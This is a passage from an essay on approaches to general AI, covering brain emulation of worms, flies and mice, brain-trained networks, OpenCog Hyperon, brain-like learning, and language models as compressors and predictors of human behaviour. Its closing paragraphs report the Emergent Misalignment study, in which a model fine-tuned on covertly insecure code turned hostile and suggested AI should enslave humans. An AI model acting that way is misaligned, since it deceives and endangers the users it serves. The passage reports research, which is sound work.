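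*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains that electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. To turn the map into a model, modellers have to estimate these properties from recordings of living brains or from knowledge of similar cells.

A computer then runs the model together with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected these additions to add little computation. They estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of their estimate for a brain of simplified spiking neurons.

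Emulating a brain requires knowing its parts, its connections and the rules by which each part changes, but not how it produces thought. The brain must also have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer workings make no difference to the larger ones. An engineer can emulate a computer by tracking its bits without simulating the electric currents, but predicting the flow of turbulent water requires simulating even the smallest eddies because it has no such level. If brains also lack one, no simplified model of a brain can be an emulation.

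### Levels of detail and their cost

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from the modules of classic AI down to quantum states. The table gives five of them, with the requirements estimated in 2008 for a human brain. The last column shows the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power, first if prices fell at the rate for supercomputers and then at the rate for ordinary computers.

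| What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 / 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 / 2042 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 / 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 / 2087 |
| Every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 / 2201 |

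Most participants in the workshop expected that an emulation would need to model spiking neurons, their internal voltages or their chemistry. The estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second for spiking neurons looks ten times too low, because 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times per second with 10 operations per update, require 10¹⁹. By the roadmap's estimates, an error of this size moves the projected date for emulation by only about five years.

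Newer estimates are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the model treats the neuron as one compartment or five. For a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons, this comes to about 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes. The roadmap's figure for spiking neurons would be 10¹⁵ operations per second when scaled down to a mouse, which has 0.1% as many synapses as a human. One modern graphics chip computes fast enough to simulate the mouse brain but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the model would need at least four chips, and communication between them would slow it down.

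Researchers have run simulations of nearly human size on large computing clusters, using simplified neurons, but they have no human connectome to put into them. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre. The cost of reconstruction per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $10 trillion.

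### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has some 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of work, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't respond to what it touches.

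BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes this loop. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Zhao's team checked five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings. The team adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in living worms, with a mean squared error of 0.076. This means a typical error of about 0.28, which is large for a quantity that runs from −1 to 1. The zigzagging is better evidence because the model produced it through its body and surroundings, but it is only one behaviour, and one that worms in general share.

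A worm's wiring is a poor guide to how signals travel through its nervous system. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one by one and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the connectome suggests, because neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that act outside synapses. No simulation of the worm includes them. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also vary between worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 connectome combined sections from five animals, so even a perfect model of it would not be a copy of any individual worm.

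### The fly

The FlyWire project published the connectome of one female fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its errors. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model with very few assumptions. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total, which slowly leaks away, reaches a threshold. The threshold and rate of leakage are the same for all neurons. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses times a single constant, and it is positive if the neuron sending the signal excites others and negative if it inhibits them. If one neuron makes 20 excitatory synapses onto a cell and another makes 5 inhibitory ones, a spike from the first raises the cell's total four times as much as a spike from the second lowers it.

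Shiu's team set the constant using a known reflex, in which a fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis (its feeding tube). They chose a value so that activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron for this movement fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then predicted which neurons would respond to various tastes and touches, and what effect silencing or activating particular cells would have. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, report that 91% of 164 such predictions agreed with experiments.

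This is an impressive result for a model with one fitted parameter, but it mostly concerns feeding and antennal grooming. The simulated neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The experiments also used flies other than the one whose brain was imaged, so they tested whether the model behaves like flies in general rather than like that individual. Press accounts have been imprecise about the result. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* presents the 91% as accuracy in reproducing behaviour, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95% for predicting a simulated fly's movements, although Shiu's 2024 model had no body.

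In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, said it had given the model a body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviours. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how it works. Every 15 milliseconds, the system converts events such as contact with food into electric currents in the model's sensory neurons. The activity spreads through the network, and a few output neurons control the body. Two steer, one sets walking speed and another extends the proboscis.

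These few signals do not specify how to move six legs. Michael Andregg of Eon said the original scan covered only the brain, so his team could not trace the real motor neurons and instead linked the brain's signals to movement patterns in an existing model of the body. He added that the simulated fly's synapses don't change, so it can't form long-term memories. The connectome may determine when the fly turns, but the ready-made body produces much of the walking movement. Researchers could test how much by shuffling the connections at random and seeing whether the fly still walks to its food and eats. Outsiders could not easily try this at the time of the announcement because, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted, Eon had not released the code that joins brain to body.

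A newer connectome could remove part of this problem. MaleCNS, from Google and the Janelia Research Campus, maps a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries commands to the body. It covers over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Within days of its release, programmers had connected it to video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Leong took these demonstrations as proof that the map is useful in practice.

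The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) was less impressed after examining how the demonstrations worked. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, he reports that the Beat Saber player had overlearned a single song and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or used training to adjust the connectome itself, and their success may owe little to the fly's wiring. He says that getting a complete loop from sensation to movement out of an intact connectome remains a research problem.

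Flies would make good subjects for testing the emulation of an individual, because even genetically identical flies differ in stable habits, such as a preference for turning left or right that lasts for days. An emulation of a fly that prefers turning left should also prefer turning left. The test would require observing a fly's habits and recording its brain activity before destroying the brain to scan it. Zanichelli and colleagues list a fly connectome with extensive recordings from the same animal among future projects.

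### The mouse

The MICrONS consortium has collected such paired data for part of a mouse's visual cortex. It recorded about 75,000 neurons for nearly 20 hours over six days while the mouse was awake, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same region. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

Having both kinds of data from the same tissue lets researchers study how wiring relates to activity. With the fly and worm connectomes, they can do this only by comparing different animals. The mouse recordings took 6 to 10 readings per second, though, too few to register every spike of a neuron that may fire 50 times a second. The cubic millimetre is also only about 0.2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the mouse as proofs of concept in which software fills in most of the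 connections by statistical rules. Such a model may reproduce the general activity of a mouse's cortex, but it can't contain a particular mouse's memories.

Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. Current mapping projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. The largest recordings of individual neurons cover about a million at a time, or around 1.4% of the brain's neurons. Unless scanning becomes far faster, Eon would have to guess most of the wiring to meet its schedule.

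### Turing's Wager

The shortage of scans would matter less if researchers could work out a brain's program from its behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing argued that even a thousand years of observation would probably not reveal the rules of a small computer program. He had set up one that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Trying all 10¹⁶ possible numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. Later writers call this argument Turing's Wager and apply it to the brain, which is far more complicated than his program.

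A machine's behaviour can contain enough information to identify its program and still be useless in practice. AIXI would eventually learn to predict Turing's machine, but only with unlimited computation. People's behaviour often doesn't even contain enough information. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, for example. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something.

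Advocates of emulation respond that a scan records the brain's structure directly. Anyone who could open Turing's machine and print out its 1,000 units of storage could run the program elsewhere without studying the machine's replies or understanding how it worked. This seems to answer the wager in principle, because the wager concerns only what an observer can learn from outside.

In practice, a connectome leaves out many of the numbers an emulation needs. According to Mineault, these include the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers have to infer them from neural activity, which is a smaller version of Turing's problem. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many different sets of numbers often fit the same passive recordings.

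The smaller problem is easier than Turing's for two reasons. Experimenters can stimulate a single neuron and observe its neighbours, whereas Turing's observer sees only final answers. They can also use the connectome to choose which neurons to test. Only about 0.01% of pairs of fly neurons are directly connected, which leaves roughly 2 million pairs to measure out of 20 billion. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed using this approach to determine how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

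### Coarser and partial copies

An exact copy may be more than anyone needs. Shiu's team, for example, simplified the neurons. The roadmap's levels suggest how much can be simplified before the result is no longer a copy of a particular person. A model of spiking neurons can keep every connection in the original brain. A coarser model replaces individual neurons with averages over groups of them, and a still coarser one uses a map of brain regions that is the same for the whole species. John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought that copying an individual would require modeling at least spiking neurons, while others thought it would also require modeling the neurons' internal voltages.

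The fly model is the best evidence that simple neurons can be enough, at least for a reflex. BAAIWorm provides some evidence against this. When its makers removed the neurons' branches, activity across the whole network changed and the worm moved forward less well. However, they had tuned the model with the branches in place, and a model without them might have worked if they had retuned it.

Learning is harder for simple models to reproduce. A human emulation with fixed synapses might begin a conversation convincingly but not remember it the next day. It would still have the original's old memories, if the connections hold them, but it would soon behave unlike the original. Researchers could judge whether a simplification is acceptable by comparing the change it makes in behavior with the differences between individuals. If simplifying the neurons alters a fly's turning habit more than replacing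 the fly with its sister would, the model is no longer a copy of that fly.

Emulating only some regions reduces the work further. A mouse's neocortex has about 8.6 million neurons, or 12% of those in its brain, and the cerebellum has most of the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Shiu's model narrowly meets that threshold, with more than 127,400 of about 140,000, while BAAIWorm includes only 45%.

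Partial models have had some success. Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring of a small part of the fly's visual system to build a network of about 45,000 neurons, then adjusted its unknown parameters until it could detect motion in films. They didn't train it on recordings from flies, but its neurons still developed properties known from real fly neurons, such as responding to movement in one direction. Giving the synapses the wrong signs or changing the wiring spoiled the result, so this network did depend on the connectome.

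Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons that help a young zebrafish hold its eyes still. Their model of this one fish correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position was distributed among the same types of neuron in 20 others. This is good evidence that the model captures the circuit, and that little about the circuit is specific to the individual fish. A partial emulation could in theory preserve something personal, such as a skill. But the emulated region would normally exchange signals with the rest of the brain, and the emulation's makers would have to replace those signals with something else, so the finished agent would be partly a copy and partly another design.

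### Editing a finished emulation

Someone with a complete emulation could also change it, perhaps to make it less fearful or more patient. Making such changes deliberately requires a good deal of understanding of how the brain works as a whole, although copying the brain requires little. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible that researchers could learn everything about a brain's parts and their interactions without learning how these produce intelligence. The researchers could then have an emulation without knowing which synapses to alter.

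Most existing experiments test deletions. Shiu's team silenced neurons in their model and compared the effects with those of genetically silencing the same neurons in living flies, which is direct evidence that a model can predict the result of a simple edit. The effects of a deliberate improvement are harder to predict. Some single neurons in the worm regulate several behaviours, so an edit aimed at one behaviour may alter the others. With an emulator, researchers could give edited and unedited copies of a brain the same experiences and compare them, which is impossible with a living brain, though they still could not be sure how the copies would behave in situations they had not tried.

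By the roadmap's criterion, a lightly edited emulation is still a copy of the original because its activity remains closer to the original's than to anyone else's. This criterion is permissive enough to include an emulation that kept a man's memories and skills but lost his sense of guilt, even though it might treat his family very differently.

### Networks trained on brain recordings

The loosest use of a brain is as a source of training data. In *WBE and DRL*, the writer Gwern argues that people who discuss artificial brains wrongly assume an AI must either learn everything from scratch or be built by scanning a brain neuron by neuron. He credits the Reddit commenter starspawn0 with a middle option, in which developers train an ordinary neural network partly to imitate recordings of human brain activity or eye movements. Such a network learns from measurements of people, unlike AI that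 only borrows the brain's algorithms.

Suppose a network that classifies photographs treats a husky and a wolf as very different, with a distance of 0.9 between their internal representations. If the same photographs produce similar activity in people's brains, with a distance of 0.2, training could add a penalty of (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 to the network's score and adjust its connections to reduce the penalty. The network would then learn which images people find alike as well as which labels are correct.

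In a more ambitious version, developers would record many people's brains as they viewed the same images, then train the network to match each person's recordings in turn. After each round, they would adjust the network's starting point so it could match the next person sooner. Gwern hopes the starting point would come to contain the general algorithm that every human brain carries out in its own way. The result would not be a copy of anyone, and he doesn't claim it would be.

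Gwern's evidence is a list of prototypes from 2014 to 2019, in which researchers used eye tracking, scalp electrodes or brain scanners to help networks with tasks such as recognising images and shortening sentences. He found it remarkable that these worked at all, but conceded that they weren't necessarily the best systems at any task and suspected that adding ordinary data would usually work as well. A fair test would give one network brain recordings and an otherwise identical network extra labelled images that cost the same to collect. Gwern also thought this method could plausibly lead to AGI long before whole brain emulation, since it doesn't need the detailed brain scan that emulation does. The comparison with emulation is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect the method to beat networks trained without brain data.

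Work on animals gives a better idea of what a network can learn from recordings. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to predict the next moment of neural activity. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predictions six to nine times as long would require about 8,400 worms, extrapolating from how fast the error fell with more data. Immer and colleagues trained a network on recordings of some 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish. Training it first on two other fish did not improve it. Two fish are too few to rule out that combining data from many brains could produce a general model, but so far that idea lacks support even in an animal with a hundred thousand neurons.

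Cowley and colleagues came closest to recovering a brain's inner workings from behaviour. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing a different one of 23 types of visual neuron in each group of males. Their network had one unit for each type. When they trained it on males that lacked a type, they switched off the corresponding unit, so the network had to learn what each type contributes to courtship. They then recorded the activity of five of the types in living males. Although the network was trained without any neural recordings, its units' responses had a correlation of 0.35 with those of the real neurons, accounting for about 12% of the variation.

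## Designs that borrow from both ends

Most people who try to build a general AI combine ideas from formal theory with ideas or data from human minds, rather than approximating AIXI or copying a brain. Much of the engineering comes from neither source. Goertzel's OpenCog, AI based on how the brain learns, and language-model agents combine the two in quite different ways.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

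In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, Goertzel described OpenCog as software inspired by mathematics and cognitive science. He thought brain emulation was much further off.

The mathematics is clearest in OpenCog's reasoning engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). PLN gives each statement a strength, which estimates a probability, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. In a simple version, n observations give a confidence of n/(n + k), where k is a constant. If k is 10, ten observations give a confidence of 0.5 and ninety give 0.9.

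PLN derives new statements from old ones by fixed rules. Suppose 80% of a shop's plants come from greenhouses, and 90% of greenhouse plants die in a frost. Suppose also that half of all plants come from greenhouses and that 60% of all plants die in a frost. Then 30% of plants grown elsewhere must die in a frost, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. PLN estimates that a frost would kill 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the shop's plants.

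This takes little computation because PLN assumes that the shop's plants are typical of greenhouse plants and of other plants, whereas AIXI would weigh every computable way they might differ. PLN also doesn't need a single prior because, as Goertzel explained in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, it extends imprecise probability, which works with a range of priors. A reasoner who knows almost nothing about frost could start with a range of 10% to 90%.

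Pei Wang, who worked with Goertzel on an earlier system, designed a rival logic, NARS, that leaves out the overall frequencies of greenhouse plants and frost deaths. According to *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain* (2024), the two logics often agree on strength multiplied by confidence when such frequencies are highly uncertain. The paper leaves intensive numerical simulations and practical examples to future work, so it is unclear how often the difference would matter in a working system.

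The arrangement of OpenCog's modules comes from ideas about human minds. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes how a brain stuck on a problem in one kind of memory translates it into another. OpenCog's designers wanted its modules to help each other in the same way, which they call cognitive synergy. In a greenhouse, for example, the reasoning engine might have too many possible explanations for wilting plants. A module that searches for patterns could find that plants wilt after hot nights, and a module that learns small programs could then write a new schedule for the vents.

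The modules share a memory called the Atomspace, a network in which a link can join several items or other links. This lets it represent a statement about a statement, such as one person's doubt about another's claim. In Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, programs are also entries in the Atomspace. If the Atomspace contains the rule that all humans are mortal, a program can use it to infer from Socrates being human that he is mortal. Another program could find the same rule and rewrite it. These features draw more on database and programming language design than on psychology or the theory of ideal agents.

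The Hyperon team still has the aim Goertzel had in 2012, to build a roughly human-like architecture that acts more rationally than people do. They write that because Hyperon does not copy the human mind in detail, it is not limited to human levels of rationality, creativity, ethics or compassion. Some of Goertzel's defenders argued in 2012 that a human-like design would probably have human-like values. The team's claim weakens that argument, because an architecture loose enough to allow more compassion than people have may also allow less.

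Hyperon's goals are also less like AIXI's than the phrase "more rational" suggests. In 1991 Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he used program length to make "complex" precise, much as Legg and Hutter later did. But by 2012 he doubted that a real system could act only on explicit goals, because pursuing them takes so much computation. David Weinbaum, a philosopher of complex systems, later persuaded him that an intelligent system might drop its goals and form new ones as it reorganises itself. The Hyperon team now wants a system with both explicit goals and goals that arise by themselves, whereas AIXI maximises reward for as long as it runs.

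Progress has been slow. Goertzel estimated in 2012 that his team had implemented about half of OpenCog's design. Some of its developers later connected it to Torch, a neural network library, and found that OpenCog ran far more slowly than the networks. Around 2020 the developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch. Mindplex's *ELI5* describes the result as a central Atomspace with other programs plugged into it, possibly including language models. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a report in December 2025 that Hyperon was supporting pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics.

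Such projects may be useful without showing that cognitive synergy works. A direct test would give the same tasks to the full system and to its modules running separately with the same computing power. If the shared memory matters, the full system should solve problems that none of the modules can solve alone.

The main objection to cognitive architectures comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems that rely on their designers' ideas about how minds work. Goertzel and colleagues reply that current language models are too simple in structure to reach human-level intelligence. They may be right that getting there will require more complex structures, but so far simple structures have achieved much more than elaborate ones.

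### Learning the way a brain does

Designers would have less need to invent modules if the brain relied on one general method of learning. Jacob Cannell argued that it does in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). His universal learning machine starts with a weak prior over programs, an initial utility function and a learning algorithm, and it learns nearly everything else from experience. Cannell considered AIXI one way to formalise the idea, though he called it "dumb as a rock in any practical sense". According to the rival theory, evolved modularity, evolution gave us many specialised mental programs for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators.

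Cannell argues that genes can't carry much information. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while the human genome has about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters, or 6 billion bits. Even if the genome only specified synapses, it would have just 0.00006 bits for each. It must therefore contain general rules for building large regions. This limit excludes an innate list of connections, but not innate specialisation, because a short rule can build an intricate structure.

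The experimental evidence is stronger. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual areas, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as normal ferrets. Some blind people can navigate by making clicks and listening for echoes, and brain scans show they process the echoes largely in regions that other people use for sight. A device that converts images into sensations on the tongue has given blind people a primitive form of vision.

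A reader of Cannell's post objected that these abilities might be an inefficient fallback for when specialised modules fail. The reader pointed out that the same functions appear in the same places in almost everyone's brain, that damage to certain regions can leave a person unable to recognise faces, and that many newborn animals can already do complicated things. Cannell replied that damaging a region also destroys whatever it has learned, and that animals with small brains and short lives gain less from learning and so rely more on innate circuits. For example, removing the cortex affects a rabbit's movements much less than a large primate's.

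Cannell's answer works for an adult who loses the ability to recognise faces after a stroke. It works less well for someone who never had the ability, because they hadn't lost anything they had learned, and a fully general cortex should have been able to use another region. The rewiring evidence, which he called decisive, mostly concerns the senses. Nobody has shown that every patch of cortex could learn language or produce envy if it received the right inputs.

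Cannell's plan for AI takes its general learning rule from formal theory and its layout from the brain. He suggested that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work as a switchboard, controlling which regions exchange information. With 100 regions there are 10,000 possible connections, and a controller in which every connection influenced every other would need 100 million links of its own, though the brain presumably uses far fewer. Cannell thought an AI's character would depend mainly on its training, and he proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds that contained no computers, without telling them they were in a simulation.

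Cannell also cited the success of neural networks as evidence that general learning is enough. The same reader warned that people tend to claim the brain works like whichever AI technique is in fashion, and noted that the networks of 2015 needed far more examples than humans do. Language models have since supported Cannell's prediction that simple learning methods would achieve a lot with more computation, but they need even more examples than the 2015 networks did.

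Cannell's machine still needs a utility function, the part that AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has focused on. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he describes the human brain as a reinforcement learner that builds a model of the world over a lifetime and plans with it. The rewards come from innate drives, including friendship, compassion, envy and boredom. In his wider work on brain-like AGI, he places most of the learning in the cortex and related regions, and most of the innate machinery in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

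Taste is a simple example of this division. Infants innately prefer some tastes over others, but adults can come to enjoy coffee and beer through experience. The division also explains why people raised in very different societies nearly all want company and approval. A general learning algorithm can't explain this alone, because it could learn to prefer solitude just as easily.

AIXI has a similar structure, with learned hypotheses about the world and rewards that it doesn't choose. Byrnes wants to make the rewards more human by discovering the brain's reward function and giving AI something like the better parts of it. This would require much less than an emulation because it wouldn't need the learned contents of any particular brain. He thinks connectomes would be extremely helpful because they could reveal how the innate circuits work.

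The hardest part is explaining how an innate circuit could reward compassion. Suppose a woman hears over the phone that her friend has lost his job. The words don't sound innately sad, so the sadness depends on what she has learned about language, work and her friend. The innate circuit has to detect that sadness through some signal it can recognize without learning, and nobody knows in detail what that signal is.

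Even the right reward function might not produce the right agent. Byrnes says he couldn't guess in detail what an AI with human social drives would end up wanting, but he would trust it in the same sort of way he trusts the next generation of humans. This comparison leaves out that children spend years depending on others and, as adults, have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours. A drive for approval might lead to very different behaviour in a machine that could copy itself or alter its own rewards.

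### Predicting text and compressing it

The training of language models has an exact connection with part of the theory behind AIXI, although the models were not an attempt to approximate it. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, its developers adjust its parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. They do this by minimising the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token.

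This is also the average number of bits per token that the model would need to compress the text. In arithmetic coding, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, then divides that part in the same way for the next one. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final part is 1/64 wide. It takes about log₂ 64 = 6 bits to identify, and a receiver with the same model can use those bits to recover the text. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would need only about 3 bits.

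Solomonoff induction is the ideal case. If the shortest program that outputs a text is K bits long, Solomonoff's predictor gives the text a probability of at least 2^(−K), so it can compress the text to about K bits or fewer. No practical compressor can do much better, because its decompressor and the compressed file together form a program that outputs the text. A language model that gets better at prediction therefore moves closer to the performance of Solomonoff's predictor, however it works internally.

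Several researchers who had worked on AIXI, including Hutter, Orseau and Veness, helped to test this connection. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress images and speech. Although its training data were mainly text, it reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, which was designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which was designed for sound, reduced the recordings to 30.3%. The model could do this because it adapts to patterns in the data it has just processed, without any change to its parameters.

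The comparison overstates Chinchilla's compression because it leaves out the size of the model, whereas Solomonoff's theory counts every bit of the decompression program. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it saves on a one-gigabyte file.

But a sender need not transmit the parameters. Suppose developers train a model in a single pass over 10 trillion tokens, or about 40 terabytes of text, with an average loss of 2 bits per token over the whole run. The sender can encode each batch with the model as it was just before training on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch, then repeats the training step to get the model needed to decode the next one. The message takes 20 trillion bits, or 2.5 terabytes, plus a short program that specifies the training. By this measure, a large language model compresses its own training data well, though it is a poor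 way to send one small file.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to Solomonoff induction by changing the training data. They generated random programs for a universal Turing machine, ran them for a limited time and trained networks to predict the output. Since short programs turn up more often than long ones in such a sample, the best predictor for these data is a version of the universal prior with limited computation. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. Some networks came close to the performance of context tree weighting, the prediction method in MC-AIXI-CTW, on data for which that method is ideal.

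*Lossless data compression by large models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier compression results with separate models suited to each type of data. These models compressed images and audio to roughly half the size that leading conventional methods achieved, and text to about a third of the size that a strong conventional compressor achieved. The paper took this as evidence that understanding data and compressing it are closely connected. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 language models and found that those that compressed text better also tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a correlation of around −0.95 between average score and the number of bits needed per character of new text.

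These results show that the analogy with universal prediction has a real basis, but large differences remain. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may fail to predict the product of two long numbers even though a short program could calculate it. It can do better if it writes out intermediate steps. Its predictions also depend on the particular collection of human documents it was trained on. Given an unfinished sentence about a wicked stepmother, it will continue with what people tend to write, whether or not that continuation has the simplest description.

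The most important difference is that AIXI uses its predictions to pursue reward, while a model trained only on text has no reward to pursue. Suppose we train such a model on thousands of chess games between beginners. As it gets better at compressing the games, it will play more like a beginner, because it will predict their blunders more accurately. AIXI could use the same knowledge to exploit the blunders and win.

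### How human the predictions are

The beginner's blunders show how a language model picks up people's habits without anyone copying a brain. To predict human writing well, a model has to reproduce regularities in what people believe, want and get wrong, but it doesn't have to acquire them as people do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, stress that language models learn from scratch by general statistical methods, and that their training differs fundamentally from how people learn language. A child might hear 100 million words by age thirteen, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times as much language, but without a body or anyone to talk to.

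The most ambitious attempt to measure the resemblance is *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). It introduced Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memorising lists and learning categories.

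The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of training. Its average loss was 0.44 per choice, using natural logarithms, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments. Llama nearly matched the specialised models even before any training on the experiments.

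A model can predict people's choices well without making choices the way people do. Suppose a man repeats his previous choice 80% of the time. The rule "predict whatever he did last" will be right 80% of the time, but a model that uses this rule to make its own choices will repeat its first choice forever. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a problem of this kind with Centaur. It predicted people well when given their actual earlier choices, but when it had to generate a whole series of choices, its behaviour differed systematically from theirs.

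Other critics looked for abilities that no human has. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) reported that Centaur could recall a list of 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, although people given the new instructions would have responded to those. It seems to have relied partly on statistical clues in the transcripts.

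Centaur's defenders could fairly say that it was meant to predict behaviour in ordinary experiments, and it does this better than its rivals. The criticisms matter more to what kind of agent it is. Memory limits influence how people plan, argue and make mistakes, so a system without them may match human choices in familiar experiments but diverge in new ones.

Language models are also poor at copying individuals, though they capture something about people in general. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, gave language models extensive information about particular Americans and asked them to answer as those people would. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's averaged about 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. The models' answers also varied less than the people's.

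The language models that most people use have had further training to behave as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model becomes able to simulate many characters by learning to predict text, because what comes next depends on who is writing. On this account, the later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. If this is right, the assistant's behaviour should depend on ideas about character that the model has learned from human writing.

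An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fits this account well. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. This effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users requested insecure code for a class.

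We can see why if we treat each example as evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning, and that a malicious one is ten times as likely to supply insecure code without saying so. After two examples the odds are about even, and after three they are about 10 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, supplying it is no evidence of malice. Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and the model still answered most of the questions normally. But the result is hard to explain if the model learned only a narrow habit of writing bad code.

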